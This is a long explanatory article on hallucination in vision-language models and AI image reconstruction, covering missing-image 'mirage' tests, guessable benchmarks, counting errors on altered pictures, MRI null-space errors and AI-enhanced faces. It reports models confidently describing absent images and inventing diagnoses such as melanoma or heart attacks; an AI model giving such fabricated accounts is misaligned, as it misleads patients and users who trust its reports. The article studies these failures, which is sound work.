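| Image | Average margin | Average probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 4.56 | 93% |
| Object's own pixels blacked out | 2.20 | 77% |
| Whole box around the object blacked out | 1.14 | 61% |
| Object replaced by a different one | 1.05 | 60% |
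| Entire image black | −0.14 | 47% |

After an image editor replaced the object, the correct answer was "no", but "yes" still scored higher on average. This preference disappeared when the whole image was black, so the question alone can't explain it. The rest of the scene probably suggested the missing object, as a plate suggests a fork. The expectation that misleads a VLM can therefore come from the picture as well as the question.

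Training encourages the use of such expectations. If a model can assign the right answer a probability of 95% from the wording of a question alone, the loss, −log P(correct answer), is only 0.05, and using the image can reduce it very little. If the wording leaves four answers equally likely, the loss is 1.39, and the image can reduce it much more. Training on many guessable questions therefore does little to teach a network to use the image for them.

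### Checking a label against control images

Chen and colleagues tested six models to find out what a VLM's answer depends on. The models were a vision transformer that takes no text, two sizes of CLIP, and the generative models LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. Each model classified pictures as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The main test used 400 regions from the Faces in Things dataset, all showing illusory faces that the annotator had not judged to be human.

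For every region, the researchers made three control images from the same photograph. The first was a square of background, taken with the same camera and lighting but with no face-like arrangement. The second was the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and local texture. The third was a flat patch of the region's average colour. If a "Human" answer depends on the face-like arrangement, it should be more common for the intact region than for any of the controls.

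The table shows how often each model answered "Human" when the question described the categories as kinds of face, such as "a human face" and "an animal face".

| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
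| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Vision transformer without text | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL differed on the other two controls as well as on the flat patches. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Human" much less often for background and shuffled tiles than for the intact regions. Qwen2-VL answered "Human" as often for background as for the intact regions, and somewhat more often for shuffled tiles.

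Qwen2-VL describes things that aren't in the image even when it doesn't have to choose a category. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 flat patches in a few words, it described a person in all 20, typically standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when they supplied no image. LLaVA-1.5 described the flat patches as walls, and SmolVLM as solid colours. But Qwen2-VL described shuffled regions, which have some texture, as mosaics and patterns, so it seems to give a stock answer when the image contains almost nothing.

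CLIP's results have a different explanation. Its caption for the "other" category was "none of the above", which describes nothing an image could resemble. Chen and colleagues then gave each category four captions, using phrases such as "household objects without a face" for "other". Across the whole dataset, this raised the share of shuffled regions that the smaller CLIP model put in "other" from 0.5% to 62%. With the new captions, that model also put 98% of the flat patches there, and both CLIP models answered "Human" more often for the intact regions than for any of the three controls.

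### Why a correct label is weak evidence

With the same wording, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labelled all 400 photographs of real faces "Human", and SmolVLM did so for 93% of them. On a test that used only those photographs, a program that always printed "human" would match Qwen2-VL's perfect score.

A "Human" answer from Qwen2-VL multiplies the odds that an image shows a real face rather than a face-like object by only about 2 (a hit rate of 100% divided by a false-alarm rate of 51.2%). The same answer from SmolVLM multiplies them by about 19 (93% divided by 4.8%). When the alternative is a flat patch, the factor for Qwen2-VL is exactly 1, so its "Human" answer does not help distinguish real faces from patches.

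Control images must therefore be able to trigger the error being tested for. When LLaVA-1.5 answers "Human", the odds that the image shows a real face rather than a face-like object rise by a factor of only 1.7. A test with blank images would miss this weakness, because the model never labelled a flat patch "Human".

### How rewording changes the result

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other wordings. One gave only the five category names. The other told the model that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened the human category to include "human-like" patterns. CLIP received matching captions. The table shows how often the two generative models answered "Human".

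| Wording | LLaVA-1.5, region | LLaVA-1.5, flat colour | Qwen2-VL, region | Qwen2-VL, flat colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 11.0% | 12.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Kinds of face | 59.0% | 0.0% | 51.2% | 100.0% |
| Face-like pattern suggested | 96.2% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 favoured the face-like regions over all three controls only with the middle wording. With names alone, it labelled flat patches "Human" about as often as illusory faces, and with the suggestive wording it labelled almost everything "Human". Some of that last increase is reasonable for objects like plug sockets, which do have a human-like face pattern, but not for patches of flat colour.

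Qwen2-VL's 0% for flat patches with the first wording probably reflects the order of the categories rather than good judgment. When given that wording without any image, the model chose whichever category came last in the list. This was normally "other", but when the researchers moved "human" to the end, the model answered "human".

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the generative ones are small, so these percentages don't describe current systems. SmolVLM is about as small as Qwen2-VL, but under every wording it gave few "Human" answers, almost all of them for face-like regions. Small size alone therefore can't explain Qwen2-VL's errors.

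### Descriptions of images nobody supplied

Much larger models also describe images they were not given. Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent the questions to models without the images. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

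The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide.

The mirage rate depends on how the researchers scored the answers. GPT-5 checked each answer for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and an answer with neither counted as a mirage. A refusal for another reason, such as a policy against diagnosing patients, could therefore have counted as a mirage.

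The rate also depends on how strictly the prompt limits the format of the answer. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported a similar test with questions about scientific charts. With the charts removed, GPT-5.2 Thinking still attempted to answer 88.8% of the questions when the prompt had strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the rules were looser. The older GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted about 34% in both cases. A model that may output only a number has no permitted way to point out that the chart is missing, so part of the 88.8% reflects obedience to the format, but this explains less of the 54%.

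Asadi and colleagues found fewer mirages in the companies' own chat applications than through the programming interfaces that other software uses. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought the rate in the applications back up. The same thing could easily happen in practice if software counts an attachment that failed to upload.

### Invented scans and disease

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, heart traces, tissue slides and photographs of moles, but attached no images. They sent each request 200 times. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but the model named diseases more often overall. Frequent diagnoses included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers.

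The model may have reproduced a pattern in medical writing rather than estimated how common disease is among patients. The request stated that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", and written discussions of medical images tend to concern people who turned out to be ill. A model that reproduces this pattern without an image will report more disease than a clinic would see. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the experiment covered only one model and one form of request. GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray when asked a Phantom-0 question about a missing one. That error could also harm a patient, by reassuring someone whose real scan nobody had examined.

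### How much of a benchmark score needs the image

Developers usually measure visual ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about pictures. Asadi and colleagues ran four models from 2025 on six of these, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model averaged between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

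These ratios make the images look less useful than they are, because the ratios include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly without images and 76% with them, a mirage score of 63%. Random guessing would get 25%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 45%. That is still high for a benchmark meant to exclude questions that a text-only model could solve.

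A language model can score well on an image benchmark by using clues in the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers the benchmark's questions tend to have, which is useless for examining a patient. The result is strong evidence against the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the multimodal models ignored the X-rays.

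Other benchmarks have similar problems. *MathSight* (July 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL did better on university mathematics without any image than either its versions with images or GPT-5. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* reports that in about a third of the pairings of eight open models with nine benchmarks, a short caption worked at least as well as the image. A caption still contains visual information, so this shows only that those questions needed little detail.

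### Guessing and cleaning the benchmarks

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1's accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when it was told. In MMMU-Pro, it scored higher when it was not told in 23 of the 30 subjects and lower in five. The usual check therefore misses some questions that models can answer without the image.

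The researchers suggest that the model has two ways of working, and that acting as if an image exists lets it use patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. But the instruction to guess also changed the prompt in other ways, for example by asking for a reason, and the study did not examine the model's internal activity. Memorised patterns probably play some part, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark.

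The proposed remedy, B-Clean, first gives every model in a comparison the questions without the images and removes each question that at least one model answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. In a comparison of three models, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, before | After | MedXpertQA-MM, before | After | MicroVQA, before | After |
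|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 41.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% | 52.3% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

Many of the removed questions may have been good. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), and B-Clean would remove those questions even if they all required the image.

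The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. Every model got all of them wrong without the image, so a model that ignored images and always repeated its text-based answer would score 0%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, perhaps because it often repeated its text-based answer. Asadi and colleagues caution that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

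Even that comparison is uncertain when scores are close. The order of the models changed on two of the benchmarks, but the new gaps are so small that they could easily be due to chance. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by the equivalent of about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten out of 514.

### Does a missing image test vision?

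One could object that none of this concerns vision, because a model without an image has no visual evidence to misread. Its answers would then reflect only how it completes text and how badly people write test questions. The effect of OpenAI's format rules and the text-only model's success both support this objection.

The objection holds for the benchmark scores, but a system that reports on images also has to detect when it has none. Tests with missing images can't show how a model weighs visual evidence against expectation, so researchers have to test that with an unrelated, degraded or altered image. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of mirages in a model's internal activity, notes that the output alone can't reveal a mirage when an image is present.

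VLMs also produce mirages when the image is unrelated to the question. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs in June on 19,004 samples with images that were relevant to the question, unrelated to it, blank or noisy. Mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. The models received image tokens, so a failed upload can't explain the result.

Results with degraded images are more mixed. Lan and colleagues asked seven open models whether photographs contained particular objects, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. Blacking out the top half of each photograph lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 97% to 86%, so the model was using the image. With an entirely black image, four of the seven models answered "no" to all 300 questions. The benchmark marked half of these answers wrong because the original photographs contained the objects, but "no" is correct for a black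 image. Gemma 3, by contrast, answered "yes" to about 36% of the questions.

A model can pass this test and still invent objects when describing a picture. On a separate test of free descriptions, *Seeing without Looking* reports a hallucination rate of 95.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B without visual information, compared with 32.8% with the original photographs. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B had a rate of 5.1% without visual information. The researchers warn that the automatic scoring may have contributed to such extreme figures.

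Heavy noise made "unknown" a reasonable answer. Gemma 3 gave it for 78% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%, but the other five models gave it for at most about 16%. Gemma 3's other 65 answers in heavy noise were all "yes", and 26 of them were wrong.

### Counting legs on altered animals

Vision-language models can describe the familiar version of an object even when the image clearly shows something different. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version.

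This average covers seven tasks. One asked yes/no questions about optical illusions, and the models scored 50.9% on it, about what guessing would achieve. The other six all involved counting, and the models averaged only 11.4% on them. They averaged 2.1% on animals with an extra leg.

The models' vision encoders are unlikely to be the cause of these errors. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from VLMs' vision encoders, and it counted the legs correctly 95% of the time, so the features contained the necessary information. The researchers could not examine the features of the five commercial models. Removing the background raised those models' accuracy to 38.1% and lowered the share of answers matching the familiar version to 35.1%. Part of the error therefore seems to come from recognising the subject and answering from memory.

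Bayes' rule shows why a model might say that a five-legged puma has four legs. Suppose one photographed puma in a million has five legs, and the visual evidence favours five legs over four by 1,000 to 1. The odds are still about 1,000 to 1 in favour of four. A model that expects ordinary photographs would usually be right to answer "four". People also expect four legs, but a clear view of a fifth is enough to change their answer.

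A wrong count is false structure when the model reports a part that is not there, as when it answers "four" for a three-legged dog. A model that answers "four" for a five-legged puma has instead missed a real leg. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images with a part removed and images with a part added. False structure was the more common error in this test. Models gave the familiar number in 64% to 67% of cases when a part had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% when one had been added.

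### What newer models do with altered images

*CounterCount*, first released in May 2026 and since revised, tests 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered. The counts are small, so ordinary difficulty with counting should matter less. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answer of 25 people per picture was correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the familiar number. Poor counting alone should have produced a wider spread of wrong answers.

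Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to find the source of the expectation. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name did not trigger the familiar answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that recognising the subject in the picture was partly responsible. The expectation may still come from the model's training text, with the picture only triggering it.

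Warning the models that some images had been altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Such a warning should lead an ideal observer to assign a much higher prior probability to a strange count, so the small gain suggests that the models made little use of it. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning in these tests, and turning it on for four models raised their accuracy by an average of 3.8 points.

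Some newer models score far above the 2025 average of 17% on the earlier test by Vo and colleagues. AnotherWrapper's *Vlmsarebiased leaderboard*, updated in October 2026, lists scores of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro and 68.3% for Seed 2.1 Turbo. The test's images have been public for some time, so the newer models may have trained on them or on similar ones.

The newest models also count ordinary objects well. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*. These scores don't show how the two models would do on a picture of a five-legged puma, because what a model expects usually matches what an ordinary picture shows. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the normal pictures in *CounterCount*, the highest of any model, but only 47.5% on the altered ones.

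### Teaching a model to decline

Asadi and colleagues suspect that mirages result from training that rewards the right words whether or not the model used the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) gives a more specific explanation. In ordinary training, the loss never covers a question paired with a blank or unrelated image, so the model never learns how to respond to one. It answers as if it had filled in the picture from the question.

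The proposed remedy trains the model to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones, and to decline to answer when the image doesn't support an answer. Across 15 training runs on ten different models, mirage rates on invalid images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining ones occurred when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one, for example when a question about one patient's chest X-ray is paired with another patient's.

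The retrained models also declined to answer some questions whose images were valid, which is the usual cost of a stricter criterion.

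## How image reconstruction invents and erases detail

Software that turns a scanner's measurements into a picture has to give every pixel a value, whereas a VLM can decline to answer when it lacks evidence. The finished picture doesn't show which values came from the measurements and which came from the software's prior.

### Why many images fit the same measurements

The same equation describes medical scanning and the upscaling of small photographs:

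y = Ax + noise

Here x is the true image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. A is a grid of numbers that describes how the instrument turns x into y. In CT, each measurement is the total absorption along one X-ray path through the body. In MRI, each measurement is the strength of one pattern of light and dark waves in the image. In upscaling, x is the sharp photograph and y is a smaller version in which each pixel is the average of a block of pixels in x. Recovering x from y is the inverse problem.

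MRI scanners often skip measurements to save time. With fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the same y, even without noise.

Suppose an image has two pixels and an instrument measures only their sum. The true scene is (0, 10), dark on the left and bright on the right, so the measurement is 10. But (10, 0), (5, 5) and (3, 7) would also give 10. A system trained on scenes with a bright left pixel returns (10, 0), which fits the measurement perfectly but invents a bright spot on the left and erases the real one on the right.

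Many methods choose among the candidates by looking for the image that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how badly an image fits the measurements, and R(x) measures how implausible the image is. The number λ sets how heavily implausibility is penalized. In the two-pixel example, the first term is zero for every pair that adds up to 10, so only R(x) distinguishes between those pairs.

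R expresses a prior. Engineers used to design it by hand. One common design, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so using it would give (5, 5) and smooth the bright spot away. A neural network instead learns from training images what a plausible image looks like.

### The measured part and the null space

The null space is the set of changes to an image that leave its measurements unchanged. In the two-pixel example, it consists of adding any amount to one pixel and subtracting the same amount from the other. Every image x can be split into a part that the instrument measures and a part in the null space:

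x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

The pseudoinverse, A⁺, turns measurements back into an image without adding anything from the null space. For the two pixels, it divides the sum equally, so 10 becomes (5, 5). I leaves the image unchanged, so the last term is what remains after subtracting the measured part.

| Image | Sum | Measured part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: (0, 10) | 10 | (5, 5) | (−5, 5) |
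| Trained system: (10, 0) | 10 | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |
| Total variation: (5, 5) | 10 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

All three images have the same measured part. The trained system's error lies entirely in the null space, so comparing its output with the measurement can't reveal it.

Real instruments also measure some patterns very weakly. Noise can easily hide the effect of these patterns on the data, so a reconstruction method has to rely on its prior for them too, even though they are not strictly in the null space.

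### Mapping the errors that come from the prior

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021) used this split to define a hallucination map in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*. The map is the null-space part of the reconstruction minus the null-space part of the true image. For the trained system in the example, this gives (5, −5) − (−5, 5) = (10, −10).

The definition excludes pixels where the reconstruction has no null-space part, so the image (5, 5) gets a blank map even though both of its pixels are wrong. A blank map means the method added nothing of its own, but the image may still be missing real detail.

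Bhadra and colleagues tested the maps on a simulated MRI scanner that took only a third of the usual measurements. Each image had 102,400 pixels (320 by 320), so it could be changed in about 68,000 independent ways without affecting the data. Real scanners usually have several receiver coils, which provide extra information, so the simulation does not represent any particular hospital machine.

The study compared three methods. A U-Net, a network often used to turn one image into another, learned from 2,500 brain scans of adults. The other two methods, total variation and deep image prior, used no training images. Deep image prior fits an untrained network to the measurements of each new scan. The test used 69 more adult scans and 69 from a collection of scans of children with epilepsy, which were taken on different machines.

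On the adult scans, the U-Net recovered fine structures that the other methods smoothed away, and its images were more similar to the true ones in the regions with the largest structured hallucinations. On the children's scans, it produced false structures, and its images in such regions were less similar to the true ones than those from deep image prior. Deep image prior used the same network design, so the U-Net's training on adults probably explains both its advantage on adult scans and its errors on children's. The children's scans differed in several ways, including age and scanner, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

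Some false structure did not come from the prior. In one adult scan, all three reconstructions contained a false structure that the researchers found by comparing them with the true image, but it did not appear in the hallucination maps. The simulation included noise and small measurement errors, which can also create false structure.

Software can correct errors in the measured part of an image by comparing it with the scan data, but the data contain no information about the null-space part. Calculating a hallucination map therefore requires the true image. Researchers have that image when they start with a full scan and discard some of the data, but a hospital that takes only a short scan does not. Later work has produced tests and lower bounds for these errors that do not need the true image.

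### Why accuracy can bring instability

*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that better training will remove these errors. "Kernel" is another word for null space.

The core of the argument is short. Take two images, x and x′, that look different but produce nearly the same measurements. Suppose a method f reconstructs both of them with an error of at most η. Then its two outputs must be almost as far apart as the true images:

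‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − 2η

The measurements were nearly the same, so the method turned a tiny difference in input into a large difference in output. It will magnify a tiny difference caused by noise just as much.

Adding a weak measurement to the two-pixel example shows the size of the effect. The instrument now measures both the sum and the left pixel minus the right, divided by 100. The scene (10, 0) gives measurements of 10 and 0.1, and the scene (0, 10) gives 10 and −0.1. The measurements are 0.2 apart and the images are 14.1 apart, so a method that recovers both scenes exactly magnifies differences by a factor of about 71. If the weak measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its sign will be wrong about 16% of the time, and a method that uses the sign to choose between the scenes will show the bright spot on the wrong side in those cases.

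A method that always returned (5, 5) would be perfectly stable, because noise in the weak measurement would not affect it, but it would be wrong by 7.1 every time.

In a scan, x might be a healthy brain and x′ the same brain with a small tumour that barely affects the measurements. A method that has learned to show the tumour from such faint evidence will sometimes show one in a healthy patient when noise looks similar, while a method that ignores the evidence will miss the real tumour. As with the criterion in signal detection theory, reducing both errors requires better evidence, which here means more measurements.

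The argument applies to any reconstruction method, including those without a neural network, but it assumes that the measurements are linear, as in the equation above. It also assumes that there are two images that could really occur and that differ a lot but have nearly the same measurements, and that the method reconstructs both accurately.

The assumption about which images can occur is the most open to dispute. If the left pixel were always the bright one, a measurement of 10 would be enough to recover (10, 0). Prior knowledge can therefore recover detail the scanner did not measure, which is why the U-Net did so well on adult brains. Whether this works for a patient depends on how closely the patient resembles the training images, and people often have scans because something about them may be unusual.

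Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, extended the theory to non-linear measurements. They studied methods whose output always looks realistic and fits the data. Such a method can wrongly add a detail only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements. Fitting the data therefore protects patients only from false structures that the scanner would clearly have registered.

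The theorems are less informative about how often false details occur. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) summarise one result of *The troublesome kernel* as showing that hallucinations are not rare events, but they mean only that the probability is above zero. The rate could be one scan in ten or one in a billion, so estimating it requires real scans.

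### False detail in MRI scans

An early example came from the 2020 fastMRI challenge, in which teams reconstructed brain scans from a fraction of the usual measurements. One reconstruction contained an extra sulcus, a groove in the brain's surface. Buğday and colleagues reprint it next to a knee scan from another study, in which a network removed the signs of a torn meniscus. Both reconstructions look like ordinary anatomy, but the errors are visible when they are compared with the full scans. Radiologists in the challenge found that the different methods showed disease about equally well when they used a quarter of the measurements.

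Hospitals now use commercial versions of this technology, such as Deep Resolve Boost from Siemens Healthineers. A clinical study by Hakim and colleagues in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, compared its accelerated scans with standard ones. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and at least as good as in the standard scan for 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one type of MRI image within an examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Some important regions, including the hippocampus, were also less clearly outlined.

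The 84.8% is the share of sequences with new artefacts, most of which a radiologist might never mistake for disease. The network may not have caused every artefact, because the scanner also acquires accelerated scans differently from standard ones. But in two patients, bright spots in the temporal lobes could have passed for lesions, and other images from the same examinations showed that no lesions were there.

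These results also show that an image can look better while being less accurate. The accelerated scans of those two patients had less noise and slightly better overall quality than the standard ones.

Haller, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, describe errors that erase detail. A patient's standard brain scan showed several probable micrometastases (very small secondary tumours). They seemed to have gone in a follow-up scan made with a commercial AI tool, but the next standard scan showed them again. If the doctors had relied on the accelerated scan alone, they might have concluded that the tumours had disappeared.

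Haller and colleagues also describe a spine scan in which an accelerated image seemed to show a possible tumour, while a standard scan several days later was normal. The AI may not have been responsible. They suggest that the scanner's settings for the shorter scan could have changed how the fluid around the nerves appeared.

Individual cases don't show how common such errors are, and few researchers have looked for them. Haller and colleagues asked vendors for published studies of their products and received 93. Nearly all rated how good the images looked, but only 27 clearly examined small lesions. In a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, accelerated scans missed five, and faint metastases under 4 millimetres were the most likely to be missed. The researchers shortened the scans in an unusual way, so the miss rate may not apply elsewhere.

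Accelerated images can also mislead without any visible false structure. In a study of people with multiple sclerosis, software measured the whole brain as 0.9% smaller on accelerated scans than on standard ones, and the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, as 4% larger. A healthy adult loses about 1% of brain volume a year, and a person with Alzheimer's disease loses about 3%. A patient who switched from standard to accelerated scans could therefore appear to have lost an extra year's worth of brain tissue.

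### How rare are these errors?

Haller and colleagues think that hallucinations are probably rare at the speeds hospitals normally use, which are two to four times faster than a standard scan. In a series of brain images they cite, abnormalities mostly disappeared only above 24 times the standard speed. At up to 100 times, even large tumours could vanish. They also expect radiologists to notice many false lesions, because a real lesion usually appears in neighbouring slices and in other types of image.

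This argument is reasonable, but it rests on little direct evidence. The review concludes that hallucinations have not been reported with commercial tools used as recommended, yet the scan with the missing micrometastases came from a commercial tool. The caption does not give the scan's speed, so the hospital may have exceeded the recommended settings. One of the review's seven authors disclosed holding stock or stock options in Subtle Medical, which sells such software.

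An invented lesion is easier to check than an erased one because the radiologist can see it and has a reason to look for it in other images from the same examination. The accelerated scan usually replaces the standard one, so there may be no standard scan to compare it with.

### Tiny changes to the input

Buğday and colleagues tested how easily small changes to MRI data could trigger false detail. They altered data from brain and knee scans, keeping the changes too small to see in a simple reconstruction made without a network, and then processed the data with two well-known networks, a U-Net and E2E-VarNet. The resulting images contained false details, including what looked like extra grooves in the brain and changes in the shape of some knee joints.

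The researchers measured the effect with a similarity score on which 1 means that two images are identical. The altered and original inputs averaged 1.00 for every set of scans. For the U-Net's reconstructions, the average fell to 0.82 on knees and 0.68 on brains when the data came from several coils. E2E-VarNet's reconstructions changed less, averaging 0.93 and 0.98. Standard image-quality scores could not reliably separate the reconstructions with false details from the others.

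Buğday and colleagues warn that ordinary noise could cause the same errors, but their experiment can't show this because they chose the changes for their harmful effect, much as Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would fool a classifier. Haller and colleagues call such tailored noise "vanishingly unlikely" in real life. The experiment is better evidence that these networks are unstable in the way the theory describes. No radiologists took part, so it is also unclear how many of the false details would have misled one.

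### Are older methods safer?

Older methods also erase detail. Total variation and deep image prior both smoothed away fine structures in the adult scans that Bhadra and colleagues used, and a lesion lost to smoothing is missed just as much as one that a network erases. The older methods' errors may be easier to recognise because the affected region looks blurred, whereas a network tends to fill it with sharp, realistic tissue.

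Researchers disagree about whether classical methods are more stable than neural networks. Buğday and colleagues cite one study in which small, specially chosen changes disrupted both, and another which found that total variation, a classical method, is provably robust and that neural networks are resilient too. They think most of the evidence favours the classical methods, but acknowledge that there is no consensus.

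Doctors had similar worries about compressed sensing, an earlier technique that also reconstructs images from fewer measurements and is now a standard part of MRI. Its adoption is some reason to think that hospitals can learn to use a new method safely, although engineers wrote down the prior that compressed sensing uses, whereas a network's prior is hidden in its weights.

Patients find it hard to lie still during long scans, and movement blurs the image, so a shorter scan can remove one source of error while adding another. *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality* reports a 51.6% cut in scanning time for routine brain and spine examinations with comparable image quality, though the people rating the images often disagreed with each other. UCLA Health (2025) states that waiting times at its clinics with AI reconstruction fell to about a quarter of their previous length, but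 this figure is self-reported and other changes may have contributed.

The time saved also varies a lot between products. Haller and colleagues describe a study of 7,346 examinations in which one of two tools cut scanning time by up to 53% and patients' time in the room by up to 41%. The other cut scanning time by up to 27% but made no substantial difference to time in the room.

An earlier diagnosis can easily be worth a small risk of false detail, but that depends on the purpose of the scan. Missing a tiny metastasis may change little for a patient who already has several large ones, but it could change the whole treatment for a patient with no known metastases.

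### Invented faces in enhanced photographs

Many different large images of a face can shrink to the same small one. Suppose a program enlarges a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Each pixel in the small picture is the average of 4,096 pixels in the large one, so the program must work out more than a million brightness values from 256 averages. The averages preserve the rough layout of the face, but small details, such as the shape of an eyelid or the edge of a nostril, hardly affect them. People recognise each other partly by these details.

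PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University released in 2020, searches through artificial faces for one that matches a given low-resolution picture when shrunk. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. The face was a reasonable match for the pixels, so shrinking it again would not have exposed the mistake. The details missing from the pixels came from the program's image generator, which had probably learned from more photographs of white people than of Black people.

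An enhanced photograph contains no more evidence about who someone is than the blurred original. If a blurred face fits one person in a thousand, it fits about 1,000 people in a city of a million. The enhanced version shows a single sharp face, which may not belong to any of them. Anyone who compares it with a suspect's photograph, or runs it through face recognition, is partly matching against the program's assumptions about what faces look like.

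In September 2025, the FBI published grainy photographs of a man it wanted to identify after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah. People soon posted AI-enhanced versions online, with sharp faces that differed from one version to the next. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one of them and later added that AI appeared to have enhanced it. The clothing had changed as well as the face, although the original photographs showed the clothing fairly clearly. The software had therefore altered detail that the camera recorded, a kind of change that a program like PULSE tries to avoid.

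In January 2026, a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People used AI to "unmask" the officer in stills from videos of the shooting, and some then circulated the names of men who had nothing to do with it. The mask completely hid the lower half of the officer's face, so the software had to invent it. A blurred photograph, by contrast, at least limits which faces are possible.

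## Detecting unreliable perception from confidence, disagreement and internal activity

AI-enhanced photographs don't show which parts the software invented. Classifiers and VLMs, however, produce scores and internal features along with their answers, and an engineer can run them again to see whether the answer changes. Any of these might indicate that a result is unreliable.

Most research on such warnings is about recognising out-of-distribution inputs. A detector gives each image a familiarity score and flags those that score below a threshold. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and a detector that does no better than guessing has 50%. An AUROC below 50% means that unfamiliar images tend to score higher than familiar ones.

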